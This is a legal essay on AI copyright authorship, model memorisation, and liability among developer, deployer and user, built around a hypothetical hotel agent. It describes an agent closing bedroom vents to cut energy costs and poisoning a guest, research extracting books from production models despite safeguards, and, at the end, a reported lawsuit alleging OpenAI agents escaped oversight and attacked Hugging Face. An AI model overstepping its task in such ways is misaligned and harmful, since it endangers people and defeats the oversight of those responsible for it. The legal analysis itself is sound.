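Copyright usually requires very little creativity, which supports Allen's position. The Supreme Court has said that "even a slight amount" is enough. A tourist taking a photo with a phone decides where to stand and when to press the button, and the phone's software handles most of the rest. Someone who spends weeks describing a scene, its colours and its composition has made many more decisions.

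Some Chinese courts have accepted reasoning of this kind. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, which the UK Government summarises, a man made a picture with an AI tool and another person shared it online. The court found infringement because the claimant's prompts had determined certain details of the picture. In a second case, the claimant had also edited the generated image with other software, and two businesses had to compensate him for using it. The second result would be easier to reconcile with American law, at least for the edits.

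The opposing argument is that the number of decisions matters less than whether they determine the picture. The tourist's choice of angle is visible in the photograph, whereas a prompter may ask for a mood or for Renaissance style and leave thousands of visible details to the system. Protecting the output could then give the prompter rights over expression they never conceived.

Choosing among the results adds surprisingly little control. Allen's 624 prompts would have produced 624 × 4 = 2,496 images before the variations. Picking one of them settles about as much as answering

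log₂(2,496) ≈ 11.3

yes-or-no questions, and it takes far more than 11 such answers to fix the details of a picture. The calculation leaves out whatever the wording of his prompts contributed, which is where his claim has to succeed.

Those who argue that prompters are authors sometimes rely instead on *adoption*, the idea that an artist can claim authorship of an accidental result. An American court suggested in 1951 that if a clap of thunder makes an engraver's hand slip, the engraver may adopt the result and own the copyright in it. But that engraver had made the rest of the plate. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the Copyright Office a closer comparison. Someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds exactly that in a gallery does not become its author.

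The Office has the better argument when the user can only accept or reject a system's output as a whole. Its case is weaker for newer tools, and its brief in *Allen* sets aside the models released since early 2025 that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Suppose a manager tells a model to cut the second sentence, replace "unhurried" with "still" and leave everything else alone. After fifty such instructions, much of the brochure's wording may come from the manager. A court shouldn't deny authorship just because the manager typed the changes into a chat window rather than a word processor.

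### Who owns the hotel's brochure

The manager gave no such instructions that night. At most, the hotel had told the agent to attract more guests. But suppose an employee later rewrites the opening paragraph.

| Part of the brochure | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences by the agent | Nobody owns them | Perhaps the hotel, under section 9(3) | Probably nobody, without detailed prompts |
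| The employee's opening paragraph | The hotel, as employer | The hotel, as employer | Depends on employment rules and any agreement |
| The photographer's text | The photographer or a later owner | The photographer or a later owner | The photographer or a later owner |

In Britain, the hotel has a better claim to the agent's sentences than the deployer or the developer. It set the agent to work, supplied the information about its rooms and connected the agent to its website. The deployer provided the tools and the developer trained the model, but neither arranged for this hotel to have a brochure. The hotel's claim could still fail because the sentences are not original in the modern sense.

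In the United States, a rival could copy the agent's sentences but not the employee's paragraph. The hotel might also own a creative selection or arrangement if a person had made it. To register the brochure, the hotel would have to disclose and disclaim the AI-generated material unless the amount was trivial. The hotel should keep both the agent's draft and the employee's revision, because the difference between them shows what it can claim.

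### Owning a text and answering for it

American law may therefore hold that the hotel controlled the agent's writing too little to own it, and still make the hotel pay the photographer for publishing the copied passage. The hotel might call it unfair to be held responsible for the contents of a brochure it didn't author.

Authorship depends on who created the expression, while liability for infringement depends on who copied or distributed it. In Sarony's case, the lithographic company had contributed nothing to the picture of Wilde, and it was liable because it sold somebody else's expression. A bookshop can likewise be liable for selling an infringing novel without having influenced a word of it.

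The two rules also concern control over different things. The hotel chose to let an agent publish text that nobody had read, though it could have required an employee to approve the brochure first. That control is a reason to hold the hotel responsible for what it publishes, but the hotel did not choose the sentences, so it contributed no expression that copyright could protect.

Who authored a work may matter little to a claim that it copies another. In July 2026, a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers derived from his work. According to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers. That comparison would not depend on how many prompts Hachette had written.

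If an employed copywriter had produced the brochure, the hotel would normally have owned the text and been liable for any copying in it. With an agent, the hotel may still be liable but not own the text, because a model is not an author whose rights could pass to an employer. The best argument for section 9(3) is that it would keep ownership and liability together. But the hotel can use the brochure anyway, and the public has little reason to give it a 50-year monopoly over sentences that cost almost nothing to produce.

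Disclaiming ownership of an output does not remove responsibility for it. OpenAI told the British consultation that it does not claim copyright in its models' outputs. That may reassure a hotel that wants to use the text, but it is no defence against a photographer's claim that the text was copied.

The facts behind the two kinds of claim can overlap, so a company should be careful what it says about its own role. Someone who claims copyright in a picture by describing the hundreds of precise instructions they gave has created evidence that they steered the system towards it, which may be used against them if the picture resembles another artist's work. A hotel that tells the photographer's lawyers that the agent wrote everything unaided will find it hard to claim copyright in the new sentences if a rival copies them.

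## Copyright: who answers for copies in a model and its output

The photographer can show that a passage in the brochure matches the original. To recover money, the photographer must also identify who copied it. The words may now exist in the model's weights, in the draft that the deployer's servers generated, and on the hotel's website. Copyright liability is strict, so a person can infringe by accident. But American courts hold someone liable as a direct infringer only if that person's own conduct caused the copying, a requirement they call *volitional conduct*.

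### Who presses the button

The requirement comes from a dispute over posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted writings by L. Ron Hubbard, the church's founder. His messages reached the internet through an access provider called Netcom, whose computers automatically copied each one, kept it for 11 days and passed it on. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal judge in California held that Netcom had not directly infringed copyright, because direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when a company's system merely lets someone else make a copy.

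*Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* (2008) applied this to a video recorder that customers operated from home. A customer chose a programme with a remote control, and Cablevision's servers stored a separate copy for that customer. A federal appeals court held that the customer, not Cablevision, had made the copy. It distinguished asking an employee to copy something from giving an order to a system that "automatically obeys commands". This distinction reflects the instrument assumption that a person decides what to copy and the machine carries out the decision.

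Volition here means proximate cause, not a wish to infringe, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017). Two years later, in a case against the property website Zillow, the same court looked for evidence that the company had selected the material, instigated the copying or exercised control beyond the general running of its site. It upheld liability for photographs that Zillow's moderators had selected and tagged for search.

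The rule worked in *Cablevision* because the customer's command determined what the machine copied. A hotel manager who asks for a brochure also gives a command, but that command doesn't determine that the brochure will contain this photographer's passage. The deployer's servers responded automatically, as Cablevision's did, and nobody at the deployer selected the passage either.

The developer at least chose the training data. In *American Broadcasting v. Aereo* (2014), a Supreme Court case about television over the internet, Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, contrasted photocopiers with video-on-demand services. Both respond automatically to customers, but the video services "choose the content". A developer that collects a large part of the web chooses each page only in a weak sense, but that is still more of a choice than the hotel made.

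Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann (2024) call it *extraction* when a user intentionally gets a model to generate a copy, and *regurgitation* when the model generates one whatever the user intended. The volition rule suits extraction because the user acts much like Cablevision's customer. It works badly for regurgitation, which is what happened to the hotel if the passage came from the weights.

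*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that courts should pay more attention to what the user did, including how specific the prompt was and how much of the text it contained. That seems right, because a user who types in most of a page and gets the rest has contributed much more to the copy than one who asks for a brochure, and the output is weaker evidence of what the model contained.

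### What a model memorises

Researchers say a model has *memorised* a text when it can reproduce it exactly or almost exactly from its weights. Training has made each correct next word so probable that the model can generate the whole passage. The term does not imply that the model has anything like human memory.

Suppose the photographer's passage is 50 words long, and the model gives each correct word the same probability, *p*, after the correct preceding words. The chance of reproducing all 50 words is *p*^50.

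| Probability of each correct word | Chance of the whole passage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1 in a million billion |
| 0.9 | About 0.5%, or 1 in 194 |
| 0.99 | About 61% |

A match would be an extremely unlikely coincidence with a probability of 0.5, but the most likely result with 0.99. The hard cases for copyright law are in between, where a model might print the passage for one hotel and write something harmless for the next hundred.

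The share of a book that researchers can extract from a model varies greatly from one book to another. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports results for 200 books, using models whose weights anyone can download. In two of Meta's models, the researchers could extract less than 2% of most books but more than 10% of many others, and some were highly memorised. Commercial models have safeguards against reciting protected text, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues still obtained long parts of copyrighted books from four of them in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

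A low average rate of memorisation is therefore a poor defence against a particular claimant such as the photographer, who needs to know about only one text. Developers sometimes call memorisation a rare bug, and for most texts it may be rare. Researchers suspect that repetition in the training data is a major cause, so a description of a lake that dozens of travel sites have reposted would be more likely to be memorised than one that appeared once.

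### Whether the model itself is a copy

If the weights count as a copy of the photographer's text, the developer may have infringed before the hotel used the agent, and a deployer that downloads the weights makes another copy. In November 2025, two European courts reached different results on whether weights count as a copy.

GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. With web search unavailable, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of" a named song and received recognisable versions. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), Munich's regional court (LG München I) held that the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models contained reproductions of the lyrics.

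OpenAI argued that nobody could point to a set of data in the model that embodied a song, and that the probability of any sequence of words arose only when the model processed a prompt. The court replied that European law covers reproduction by any means and in any form. An MP3 file is a copy of a recording even though compression discards part of the sound, and some JPEG files spread a picture's information throughout the file. It was enough that the lyrics could be extracted from the model, so the court did not have to know how memorisation works.

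To show that users can provoke such outputs, OpenAI had given its chatbot 13 small puzzles whose one-word answers, when joined, made lines from two of the songs. The court accepted that a user can steer a model this way, but thought the example helped GEMA, because GEMA's short questions had contained almost none of the words. The lyrics were also too long and complex to have appeared by chance.

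The ruling also limited an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The court held that the exception can cover copies a developer makes while compiling training data, but not copies that remain in the model afterwards.

OpenAI's appeal went to the higher regional court in Munich. On July 31, 2026, LG München I (2026) ruled against Suno, whose model generates music. According to Conventus Law, Suno objected that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data, but the court largely sided with GEMA. Suno's objection seems weak, because a model that cannot store everything can still store some things, as the figures for books show. A better objection would concern frequency, since GEMA had repeated identical prompts between four and 176 times. If a song appeared only once in 176 attempts, that would prove that the model could produce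 it, but hardly that it was easy to obtain.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, brought a different claim in the High Court in London. It sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty relied on a rule against importing or distributing infringing copies. Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had made them in Britain.

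The judge accepted that the rule could cover something intangible, such as a file of weights. But an infringing copy must be or contain a copy, and she found that Stable Diffusion neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs. Mondaq quotes her reasoning that exposing the weights to infringing copies during training was not enough.

The *Suno* ruling probably doesn't contradict *Getty* as directly as the Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says. The Munich court found that the model contained the works in dispute, whereas the London court found that the model in its case did not. An English judge with evidence like GEMA's could apply the High Court's test and still find a copy, unless the judge held that a strong tendency to produce a text doesn't count as storing it.

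The High Court trial judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the point. The hearing is due in the week of November 9, 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Even a victory for Getty might have limited reach. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of the model brings the weights into Britain. A company that kept the weights on foreign servers and let British customers use them through a website might avoid the import rule.

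American courts have rejected claims that a model is automatically an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data, but they have not decided whether a model that has memorised a text is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect judges to take a practical approach and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, a result they find unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, but the prediction does not simply favour developers, because under this approach a model would be a copy of any work that is easy to extract from it.

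Such a test would treat the same file of weights as a copy of one book and not of another. Courts would also have to decide whose efforts to extract a text count. A filter might make a text hard to extract from a commercial chatbot, but anyone who downloaded the same weights could remove the filter. A work difficult to extract this year may also become easy to extract when somebody finds a better method, although the weights haven't changed.

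### Who wanted the text and who supplied it

A model's output can be a copy even if the model itself is not. The users in the GEMA case asked for the lyrics of songs they named, much as Cablevision's customers chose which programmes to record. OpenAI could therefore argue under *Cablevision* that the users made the copies.

LG München I held OpenAI responsible instead. OpenAI had selected the training data, carried out the training and designed the models, and users' questions specified none of the content. The court distinguished OpenAI from a company that merely hosts what others upload. It accepted that control over an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but found that simple questions were not enough.

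The judge in *Getty* reasoned similarly about trade marks. Stable Diffusion had generated some pictures with Getty's watermark. As Mondaq reports, she held Stability responsible rather than the person who typed the prompt, because Stability had ultimate control over the training data.

*Cablevision* emphasises who selected the work, while the Munich judgment emphasises who supplied the model's contents. The two tests would usually give the same answer for a conventional copying machine, but they can give different answers for a model. In the hotel's case, only the Munich approach produces a clear candidate, the developer, because nobody selected the photographer's passage but the developer's training put it into the weights. The Ninth Circuit had to decide a related question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, whether a user or a company had accessed a website.

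The Munich approach suits learned systems better because it does not require a decision that nobody made. However, OpenAI both trained the model and offered it to the public. When separate companies do these things, the court's reasons apply partly to the developer, which controlled the training, and partly to the deployer, which gave customers access to the model.

### Helping someone else to infringe

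If an American court decides that the hotel made the copy, the photographer might still sue the developer or the deployer for contributing to it. For decades, courts imposed *contributory liability* on anyone who knew of an infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. Netcom escaped direct liability in 1995, but the judge let a contributory claim continue because the company had been told about Erlich's posts and might have been able to stop them.

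The Supreme Court limited this kind of liability in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), holding that Sony could sell video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held that companies are liable if they distribute a product and actively encourage people to infringe with it.

*Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026, removed most of the contributory liability that remained between those two cases. Cox provides internet access to millions of people. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* reports that Cox received more than 163,000 notices of infringement over two years and that the litigation had led to a billion-dollar verdict against it. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’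 Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The copyright owner must prove that the provider either induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two did not accept the majority's narrow rule. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept material contribution as a basis for liability. Under the majority's rule, Netcom would probably have won on that claim too.

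A general-purpose model has so many lawful uses that it would be hard to call it tailored to infringement. The photographer would have to prove inducement, for example with an advertisement that told hotels to use the agent to copy their rivals' brochures. *Cox* therefore makes the volition rule much more important. An ordinary developer is almost safe from a contributory claim if the user made the copy, but *Cox* does not protect a developer that made the copy itself, because that developer is a direct infringer.

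The decision also changes how a developer's knowledge affects its liability. Even under the older law, a developer that knew its models sometimes reproduced protected texts, but not which ones, could argue that its knowledge was too general. The photographer could answer by sending a notice identifying the passage, after which the developer would have reason to expect another copy. After *Cox*, even a notice is not enough, because knowing that a service will be used to infringe is different from intending it. The notice might still help to prove intent if the developer responded by promoting the feature that produced the copies.

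The Munich judges gave general knowledge more weight. They noted that in 2021 researchers, including one from OpenAI, had extracted more than 600 verbatim training samples from an earlier OpenAI model. The judges concluded that OpenAI therefore knew its models could infringe, even if nobody there could have predicted which song would appear. The unsettled state of the law did not excuse OpenAI, because the company had no good reason to assume that the courts would agree with its interpretation.

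American law also recognizes *vicarious liability* for copyright infringement, which does not require knowledge. It applies to someone who can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes that the appeals court had already rejected this claim against Cox, and the Supreme Court considered only the contributory one. A deployer can supervise its agents fairly closely. But if every hotel pays the same monthly fee, the photographer will struggle to show that the deployer profited directly from this passage.

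### Independent creation

All these rules require copying, which does not include coincidental similarity. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but by some magic composed it would be an author. Claimants usually prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and produced something very similar.

A defendant who had access to a work can be found to have copied it even if they honestly deny doing so. In 1976, a New York judge found that George Harrison, who knew the song "He's So Fine", had subconsciously copied it when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". A developer whose training data includes the photographer's text is in a worse position than Harrison, because the data is a record of access and training adjusted the model's weights to predict that text.

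OpenAI tried to avoid this conclusion in Munich by arguing that its models generate text in a fundamentally new, non-deterministic way, so the usual standards for independent creation should not apply. The court rejected the defence because the lyrics were in the training data and the models had reproduced them. The court was right, even though the software picks words at random. If training has given each correct word a probability of 0.99, those probabilities are high because of the original text, and chance only affects whether the passage appears on a particular occasion.

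Claimants may find it harder to prove what was in the training data. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a case brought by a Hungarian publisher, Maciej Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He therefore treated the questions about training as hypothetical. Without the data, an expert can measure the probabilities the model assigns to the disputed words. If the hotel's model assigns very high probabilities to words throughout the photographer's passage but not to those in the sentences around it, memorisation is a much better explanation than coincidence.

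The hotel had never seen the text, but in the United States that is no defence if the words reached the brochure through an unbroken chain of copying. If the photographer registered the text in time, they can claim statutory damages, normally between $750 and $30,000 for a work. A court may lower the award to as little as $200 if the hotel had no reason to believe it was infringing, or raise it to as much as $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

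In Germany, a court can order an infringer to stop without proof of fault, but damages require at least carelessness. The German law firm Härting warns that businesses using AI tools can face both kinds of claim.

### Who pays for the photographer's text

The hotel should first find out where the agent got the passage. If the log shows that the agent opened the photographer's website and pasted the words into the brochure, this is ordinary copying, and there is no need to decide what the weights contain. Google's Gemini also retrieves web pages while it answers questions. In the Hungarian case, Szpunar advised on November 3, 2026 that using news articles this way can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His advice does not bind the court, and it concerns a special right of press publishers,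 not photographers.

If the agent opened no such page or file, the passage probably came from the weights, and the likely results differ by country.

| Rule | Hotel | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US direct infringement | Probably pays | Probably does not pay | Unsettled |
| US contributory infringement after *Cox* | Already liable as the direct infringer | Pays only if it intended infringement | Pays only if it intended infringement |
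| The Munich rulings, if upheld | Must stop, and pays if careless | May pay for making the text available | Pays for the copy in the model, and perhaps for the output |
| English law after the High Court's ruling in *Getty* | Probably pays for publishing the text | Unsettled | Does not pay for supplying the model unless it contains a copy |

The hotel's best defence under American law is that its website, like Netcom's computers, only published what an automated system sent it. But Netcom carried messages that strangers had written for their own purposes, while the hotel was advertising itself. A court could reasonably treat the hotel's decision to let the agent publish unread text as the cause of the publication.

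The photographer's case against the developer is weaker in America than in Germany, and it may depend on whether a judge treats choosing the training data as choosing what the model later copies. The hotel will therefore often be the easiest party to sue. It should take the brochure down as soon as the photographer complains, because if it knows about the complaint and leaves the passage online, it can no longer say that nobody at the hotel chose to publish it.

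## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

The guest who breathed carbon monoxide suffered a $4 million loss that three companies helped cause. The developer trained a model that sometimes closes vents, the deployer sold it without a ventilation lock, and the hotel told the system to cut the energy bill and left it unmonitored. No one at these companies decided to shut off the air, so a court can't divide the loss by asking whose decision it was, and lawyers disagree about what the court should ask instead.

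### Fault in a company's own work

Negligence is the most conventional basis for liability. A court looks at what each company's own people did, such as which tests the developer ran, whether the deployer monitored its agents, and whether the hotel acted on the warnings it received. Those are human choices, and companies usually keep records of them, so it doesn't matter that nobody specified the agent's behaviour.

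In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) considers whether courts should judge the people who build AI models as they judge doctors. Jurors in an ordinary negligence case can find a whole industry's habits unreasonable, but in a malpractice case they can decide only whether the doctor departed from practices that the profession accepts, including those of a minority school. Choi argues that this standard of *customary care* suits work in which practitioners must use judgement because the science is uncertain, some bad results are unavoidable, and society needs the service anyway. Without the standard, jurors would find fault too easily whenever a patient died.

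Model-building has some of these features. Developers choose many training settings by trial and error, and Choi regards harmful results as normal even in competent work. But much of the work is routine, and tests of a model can give more objective evidence of care than tests of conventional software. In 2024 Choi doubted that AI had become essential to society, and therefore favoured strict liability for now. The precedent is early aviation, which the first *Restatement of Torts* classed as ultrahazardous in 1938. As society comes to depend on AI, Choi expects courts to move to customary care where experts still disagree, and to ordinary negligence where they agree on a baseline.

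An industry can set a customary standard too low. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If no deployer fitted ventilation locks, a customary standard could defeat the guest's claim. Courts might reasonably defer to industry custom on the choice of training settings, but any competent engineer can judge whether a building needs a lock.

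Ordinary negligence leaves a different gap, because victims bear the losses that occur even when everyone is careful. If the deployer had fitted the effective lock, and the developer and the hotel had also been careful, there would still be one poisoning per 100 million hotel-nights. The injured guests would bear the whole expected loss, which is $730,000 a year across the 50,000 hotels.

### Judging what the system did

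Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that because AI programs have no intentions, rules that depend on intention could let everyone behind a program escape liability. They propose using objective standards instead, as the law already does with people. A driver who believes they are driving well is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down. Similarly, they argue, a company should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

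A court could then ask whether a caretaker would be careless to close the vents of an occupied bedroom. The caretaker plainly would be, and the court needn't find out why the agent did it.

The comparison must be with the particular act, because an average can hide an obvious mistake. Choi cites Mark Geistfeld's suggestion that the maker of a driverless car might escape liability if the car is at least twice as safe as human drivers. Suppose caretakers poison ten guests per 100 million hotel-nights and the agent without a lock poisons four. The agent is more than twice as safe, so a poisoned guest would lose under that test, even though an effective lock would have prevented three of the four poisonings.

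Extending employers' vicarious liability to AI agents would fill the gap that negligence leaves, because an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs however carefully it chose and supervised the employee. The main objection is that vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) rejects the extension because an AI tool is not a legal person and cannot itself be liable. Legislators could avoid this problem by making liability depend on whether the act would have been wrongful if a person had done it.

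They would also have to decide who counts as the employer. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The House of Lords held the authority liable because the hirer could tell the driver what to move but not how to work the crane. By that reasoning, the deployer is more likely than the hotel to count as the employer, since the hotel set a goal and the deployer's product determined how to pursue it.

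### Dangerous activities and animals

Under strict liability, the court would not have to make any comparison with a caretaker. American law already imposes it on activities, such as blasting, that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes adding the training and deployment of advanced AI systems to these activities.

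For the hotel agent with an effective lock, strict liability would cost the deployer

$730,000 ÷ 50,000 hotels = $14.60 per hotel per year.

The deployer could add the $14.60 to its price, so the hotels that benefit from the agent would pay for the injuries it causes. If the deployer couldn't charge that much more, it would learn that its product isn't worth the harm it does, which it would never have to find out under negligence.

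The objection is that "AI" is too broad a category. An agent that writes brochures is not dangerous in the way dynamite is, and as more hotels use building agents, it becomes harder to call the activity uncommon. Legislators could answer much of this objection by defining the activity by what the system controls, such as the air supply to bedrooms.

The law on animals is a closer fit in one respect, because nobody programs an animal's behavior. Traditionally, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if they knew that this dog was dangerous. Many American states have since made owners liable for a first bite. A deployer whose logs show 73 wrongful vent closures a year is like a keeper who knows their dog has bitten someone.

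Unlike dogs, copies of a model share the same weights, so a deployer should not be excused for the first harm at each hotel. It makes sense to apply the known-danger rule to the deployer and judge the hotel by ordinary negligence, because a hotel doesn't see the other hotels' logs.

### Insurance and losses too large to pay

A claim for $4 million is worth little against a company with no money. Compulsory insurance addresses this, and Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 provides a working model. If an insured automated car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and may then recover the money from whoever was responsible. With a similar rule for building agents, the guest could be paid while the companies were still arguing about training data. Insurers would also have reason to charge more for agents sold without a lock.

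The difficulty is that a learned system's failures may happen together. Insurers rely on most of their customers having a good year when a few have a bad one. If the deployer sent out a faulty update and every agent closed its vents on the same night, and one closure in 100 hurt somebody, there would be

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 poisonings,

or $2 billion in losses in a few hours. A government can cap the compulsory cover and make companies share losses above the cap, as the United States does for nuclear power, but some possible losses are too large for any insurer.

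Weil's proposal for *punitive damages*, a sum added to compensation in order to punish or deter, concerns these uninsurable risks. A company that causes a catastrophe may be bankrupt, or there may be no court left to hear the case, so the threat of paying for it afterwards has little effect. Weil would therefore charge for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In simplified form,

punitive damages = expected uninsurable loss ÷ chance of a smaller accident that a court can compensate.

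If releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 million. If the tendency that could cause the catastrophe also creates a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident, the award for that accident would be $1 billion. The developer's expected payment before release would then be $100 million, equal to the expected loss.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and a tenfold error in one of them makes the award ten times too large or too small. Leaving the risk out treats it as zero, though, which is probably a worse estimate. The size of the possible error is still a reason to have a regulator set the figure instead of a jury. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the smaller accident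 cost $4 million, Weil's award would be 250 times the compensation. But the Court had earlier let jurors consider the harm that a defendant's scheme might have caused, which gives the proposal some support.

### Making the system a legal person

The law could also make the agent itself liable, as it does with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots. Choi quotes David Vladeck's argument that personhood for machines able to set their own priorities "would resolve the agency question". A claimant would then have one defendant, and nobody would need to work out whether the developer or the deployer was more to blame.

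But an agent owns nothing unless somebody gives it money. If the deployer set up each agent as a legal person with $100,000, the guest would recover that amount, and the companies behind the agent might be better protected than they are now. Supporters can answer that the law should require adequate capital or insurance. But then the insurance compensates the guest, and a legislature could require the deployer to buy it without making the agent a person.

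### Whether existing law is enough

The UKJT's final statement on AI harms, published in July 2026, covers non-deliberate harm under private law, according to Lavy, Munden and colleagues in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement defines AI as autonomous technology. *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* reports that in the draft, "autonomous" described systems whose outputs nobody programs in advance. That is a better dividing line than randomness because it depends on whether anyone specified the behaviour.

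The case for leaving the law alone is that courts have always dealt with harm from agents nobody programs, such as employees and animals. They asked what the responsible person should have done, and they can ask the same about AI. The UKJT thinks a developer or deployer is very likely to be liable for autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. It also expects more autonomy to make a developer's liability more likely.

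The final statement added some detail that helps victims. A few duties, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, are *non-delegable*, meaning that whoever owes them is liable if the work goes wrong, even if they chose carefully who or what does it. So if the agent had poisoned the hotel's night porter, the hotel would probably be liable. A paying guest would find it harder to rely on such a duty.

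The UKJT also sees nothing in principle to stop courts from applying the *material contribution* rule to AI. Suppose the agent closed the vents, a heating contractor left a flue leaking, and the hotel ignored a broken extractor fan, and that any two of these would have poisoned the guest. Each company could truthfully argue that the injury would have happened without its mistake. Under the rule, it can be enough that each breach of duty contributed materially to the harm.

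English law still leaves gaps. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that strict product liability currently applies only where AI is part of a physical product, such as a robot. If the deployer sold the hotel pure software, the English guest would probably have to prove fault. If nobody was at fault or had promised otherwise, the victim bears the loss. The comparison with employees also fails, because employers are vicariously liable for their employees but, according to the UKJT, not for their AI. The UKJT's statement is not binding, and English courts have decided few cases that could test it. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, called for it to be easier to prove what caused an AI harm and who should pay.

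### What California and the European Union chose

California's legislature made a narrower change. Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316), in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section covers all three companies in the hotel case. The midnight towel program probably falls outside it, because the section defines AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, and the program only applies a rule.

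Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, said in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) that it would "help ensure there is accountability in cases where AI causes harm". The bill doesn't by itself make anybody liable. The guest must still prove negligence or a defective product, and a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* reasonably calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

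Judges will find it hard to distinguish the banned argument from the permitted one. The deployer can't argue that the agent closed the vents by itself and so nobody else is responsible, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would close vents to save energy. A skilled lawyer could use much the same evidence for either argument, so judges will have to make sure that the permitted one concerns what people could have known, not how independent the machine was.

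In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. A claimant would have had to show three things:

1. The defendant breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did or failed to do.
3. The system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage.

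The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the system's behaviour, unless the defendant proved otherwise. This would have helped a guest who could prove that a deployer skipped a required test, but not that skipping it caused the behaviour of a system with billions of weights. Companies could also have used the presumption, whereas only natural persons can claim under the new Product Liability Directive. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national rules on proving fault still apply.

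### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, the Attorney General of California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on a fault-based theory over an attack by AI agents on another company, Hugging Face. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers the community. Neither requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, and proving that intent is the main obstacle to a hacking charge.

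The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and were unpredictable, yet removed safeguards and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state can cite the models' unpredictability as a reason the attack was foreseeable because, as in *Hughes*, a kind of harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen.

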